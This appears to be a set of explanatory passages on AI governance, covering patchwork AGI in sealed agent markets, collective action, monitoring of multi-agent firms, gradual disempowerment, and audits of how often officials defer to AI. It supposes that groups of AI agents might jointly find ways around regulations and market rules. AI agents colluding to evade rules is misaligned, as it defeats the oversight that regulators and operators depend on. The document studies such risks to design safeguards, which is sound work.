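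*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might first appear as a patchwork of agents with different skills that trade tasks. Testing each agent separately could miss it. The paper proposes running such agents in markets that are partly sealed off from the rest of the economy, with checks on identity and reputation, and circuit breakers that halt activity if it gets out of control. This plan doesn't depend on settling whether the patchwork is one agent. But if it is, its members might look together for ways around the rules, and rules designed for separate traders might not be enough.

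Rules that cover one company or country have limited effect when competitors operate elsewhere. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that structural risks often require collective action, and cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals as an example of rivals cooperating.

### What should people monitor?

To check whether an automated firm is a collective agent, one could watch whether its AI services together find a way around a new regulation. In a market, it's more useful to track how quickly participants react and how many rely on the same model, since copies of one model can all sell at once without a common plan.

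The Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) covers failures in how agents interact and, separately, failures in governance. A company's supervision of its agents could therefore fail even if the agents behave well.

Signs of gradual disempowerment are harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge* (2026) studies how people use language models and warns against treating all deference to AI as a loss of power, since someone who follows good advice may get more of what she wants. The paper is more concerned with cases where relying on AI distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own. It adds that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output fitted human values less well.

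A government could record how often its officials overrule an AI system, but a low rate might mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. To find out which, auditors could slip a few plainly bad recommendations into the officials' work, with safeguards to stop anyone from carrying them out. They would also need to check what happens after an official objects, because spotting errors gives officials little power if the decision goes ahead anyway.
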